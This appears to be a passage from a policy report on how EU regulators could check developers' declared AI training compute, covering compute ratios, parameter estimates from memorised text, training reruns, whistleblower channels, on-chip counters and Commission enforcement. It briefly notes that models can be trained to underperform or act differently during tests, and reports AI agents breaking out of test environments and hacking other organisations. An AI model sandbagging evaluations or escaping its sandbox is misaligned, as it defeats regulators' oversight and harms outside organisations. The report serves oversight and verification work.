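A high ratio doesn't show that the developer lied, because a better training recipe also raises it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an honest developer would get a ratio of about ten against reference models a year older than its own. The regulator therefore needs recent reference models, but few developers publish the compute used to train their latest models.

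Distillation and reasoning post-training have the same effect. If the regulator had compared DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, R1 would probably have triggered a warning, because it seemed to match o1 with less than half the compute.

The split can help the regulator decide which explanation to pursue. Under the refitted law, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 3,000 trillion tokens to reach the performance in the table's third row, roughly 90 times as many as any open model in the earlier table used. It could not reach the fourth row with any number of tokens. These are long extrapolations, but they suggest that hidden pre-training tokens are not the explanation, so the regulator should ask about teacher models, post-training and data quality, and check the number of parameters.

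A low ratio doesn't prove that a developer is honest either, because developers can train or prompt a model to do badly on tests, as Erben and colleagues note in their discussion of benchmark thresholds. A developer that hid its compute this way would also have to hide the model's abilities from its customers, or make the model behave differently during tests.

### Estimating parameters from factual recall

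A regulator that cannot count a model's parameters can estimate them from how much text the model has memorized, because larger models memorize more. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measured how often models supplied the next word when given fragments of 37 well-known texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*. The study fitted these scores to the sizes of 19 dense models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. When it predicted each model's size from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two.

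Mixture-of-experts models are harder to measure, so the study gives only a minimum size for them. The minimum was correct for all 16 tested, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a size for both kinds of model. When the paper predicted each model's size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of predictions were within a factor of two. Its 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The training recipe is one source of error. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Llama models recalled more than their size predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less.

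The two methods can give very different results for closed models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Nikolić finds at least 111 billion parameters, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates 2.2 trillion, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.9 trillion. Both could be right if GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, but a regulator can learn little from the two results together.

Both methods underestimate the parameter counts of models that do not output information they have stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but 236 billion for version 4.8, and attributes the drop to more frequent refusals. A developer could also train a model to forget famous texts. A high estimate can therefore cast doubt on a low declared count, but a low estimate does not confirm that the count is correct.

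With a 3.2-fold margin, an estimate for the example model would have to exceed about 224 billion parameters to contradict the declared 70 billion. If the model were dense and had 224 billion parameters, training it on the declared 20 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. For a mixture-of-experts model, the same finding would be weak evidence about compute, which depends on active parameters. None of these studies estimates the number of training tokens, and nobody seems to have combined estimates of parameters and tokens to check a declared total.

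### Inspecting the run and hearing from staff

Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptographic proof of training and rerunning part of the work as two ways to audit a declared run. For a rerun, an inspector could take a copy of the model saved partway through training, repeat a short stretch with the recorded data and check that it leads to the next saved copy. The developer in the example would then have to produce records in which 20 trillion tokens lead to a model that was trained on 30 trillion. Faking those records would be much harder than entering a false number on a form, but the check requires access to the parameters, the data and suitable chips.

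An employee could expose the same lie by reporting it to the AI Office. The office now has a secure inbox where staff and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on another provider's model have a separate channel for complaints about that provider.

### What hardware could add

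Ideally, chips would count their own operations and report them in a form that the developer could not alter. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level proposals and found that billing records and coarse power monitoring are usable today, but tamper-resistant counting on the chip still needs research. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they do little to stop an owner from changing the results. One proposed set of security circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip.

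Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips and another four years for them to spread widely. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the chips would be common between late 2031 and 2034. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates for a system that rival states could trust. These range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A regulator dealing with companies could accept less security than rival states would need.

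The brief also describes the simpler option of fitting existing data centres with sealed meters for power and network traffic. The meters could confirm when chips ran and how they communicated, but not what they computed. Even a perfect operation counter would count work that the Commission excludes, so the developer would still have to break the total down.

Outside monitoring is a poor way to find undeclared training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s, about the number that 10 megawatts can power, would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. A cluster a tenth of that size, which satellites may miss, would take less than ten months. The Commission is more likely to notice the model itself once it is on sale in the EU.

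### What the Commission has done with its powers

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its new enforcement powers to demand compute figures. Its first formal requests, in August, mainly concerned safety, security and copyright. In October it asked Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings over those incidents, possibly in December. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

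The European Commission may have compute figures, since providers above the threshold must include an estimate when they notify it. The Commission says the AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since 2025, but it has not said publicly whether it has checked any compute estimate.

According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that show compliance with Article 53, which include the training compute. If the reply is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. In the United States, a state that doubted a developer's judgement that its model used fewer than 10^26 operations would probably have no declared figure to start from.
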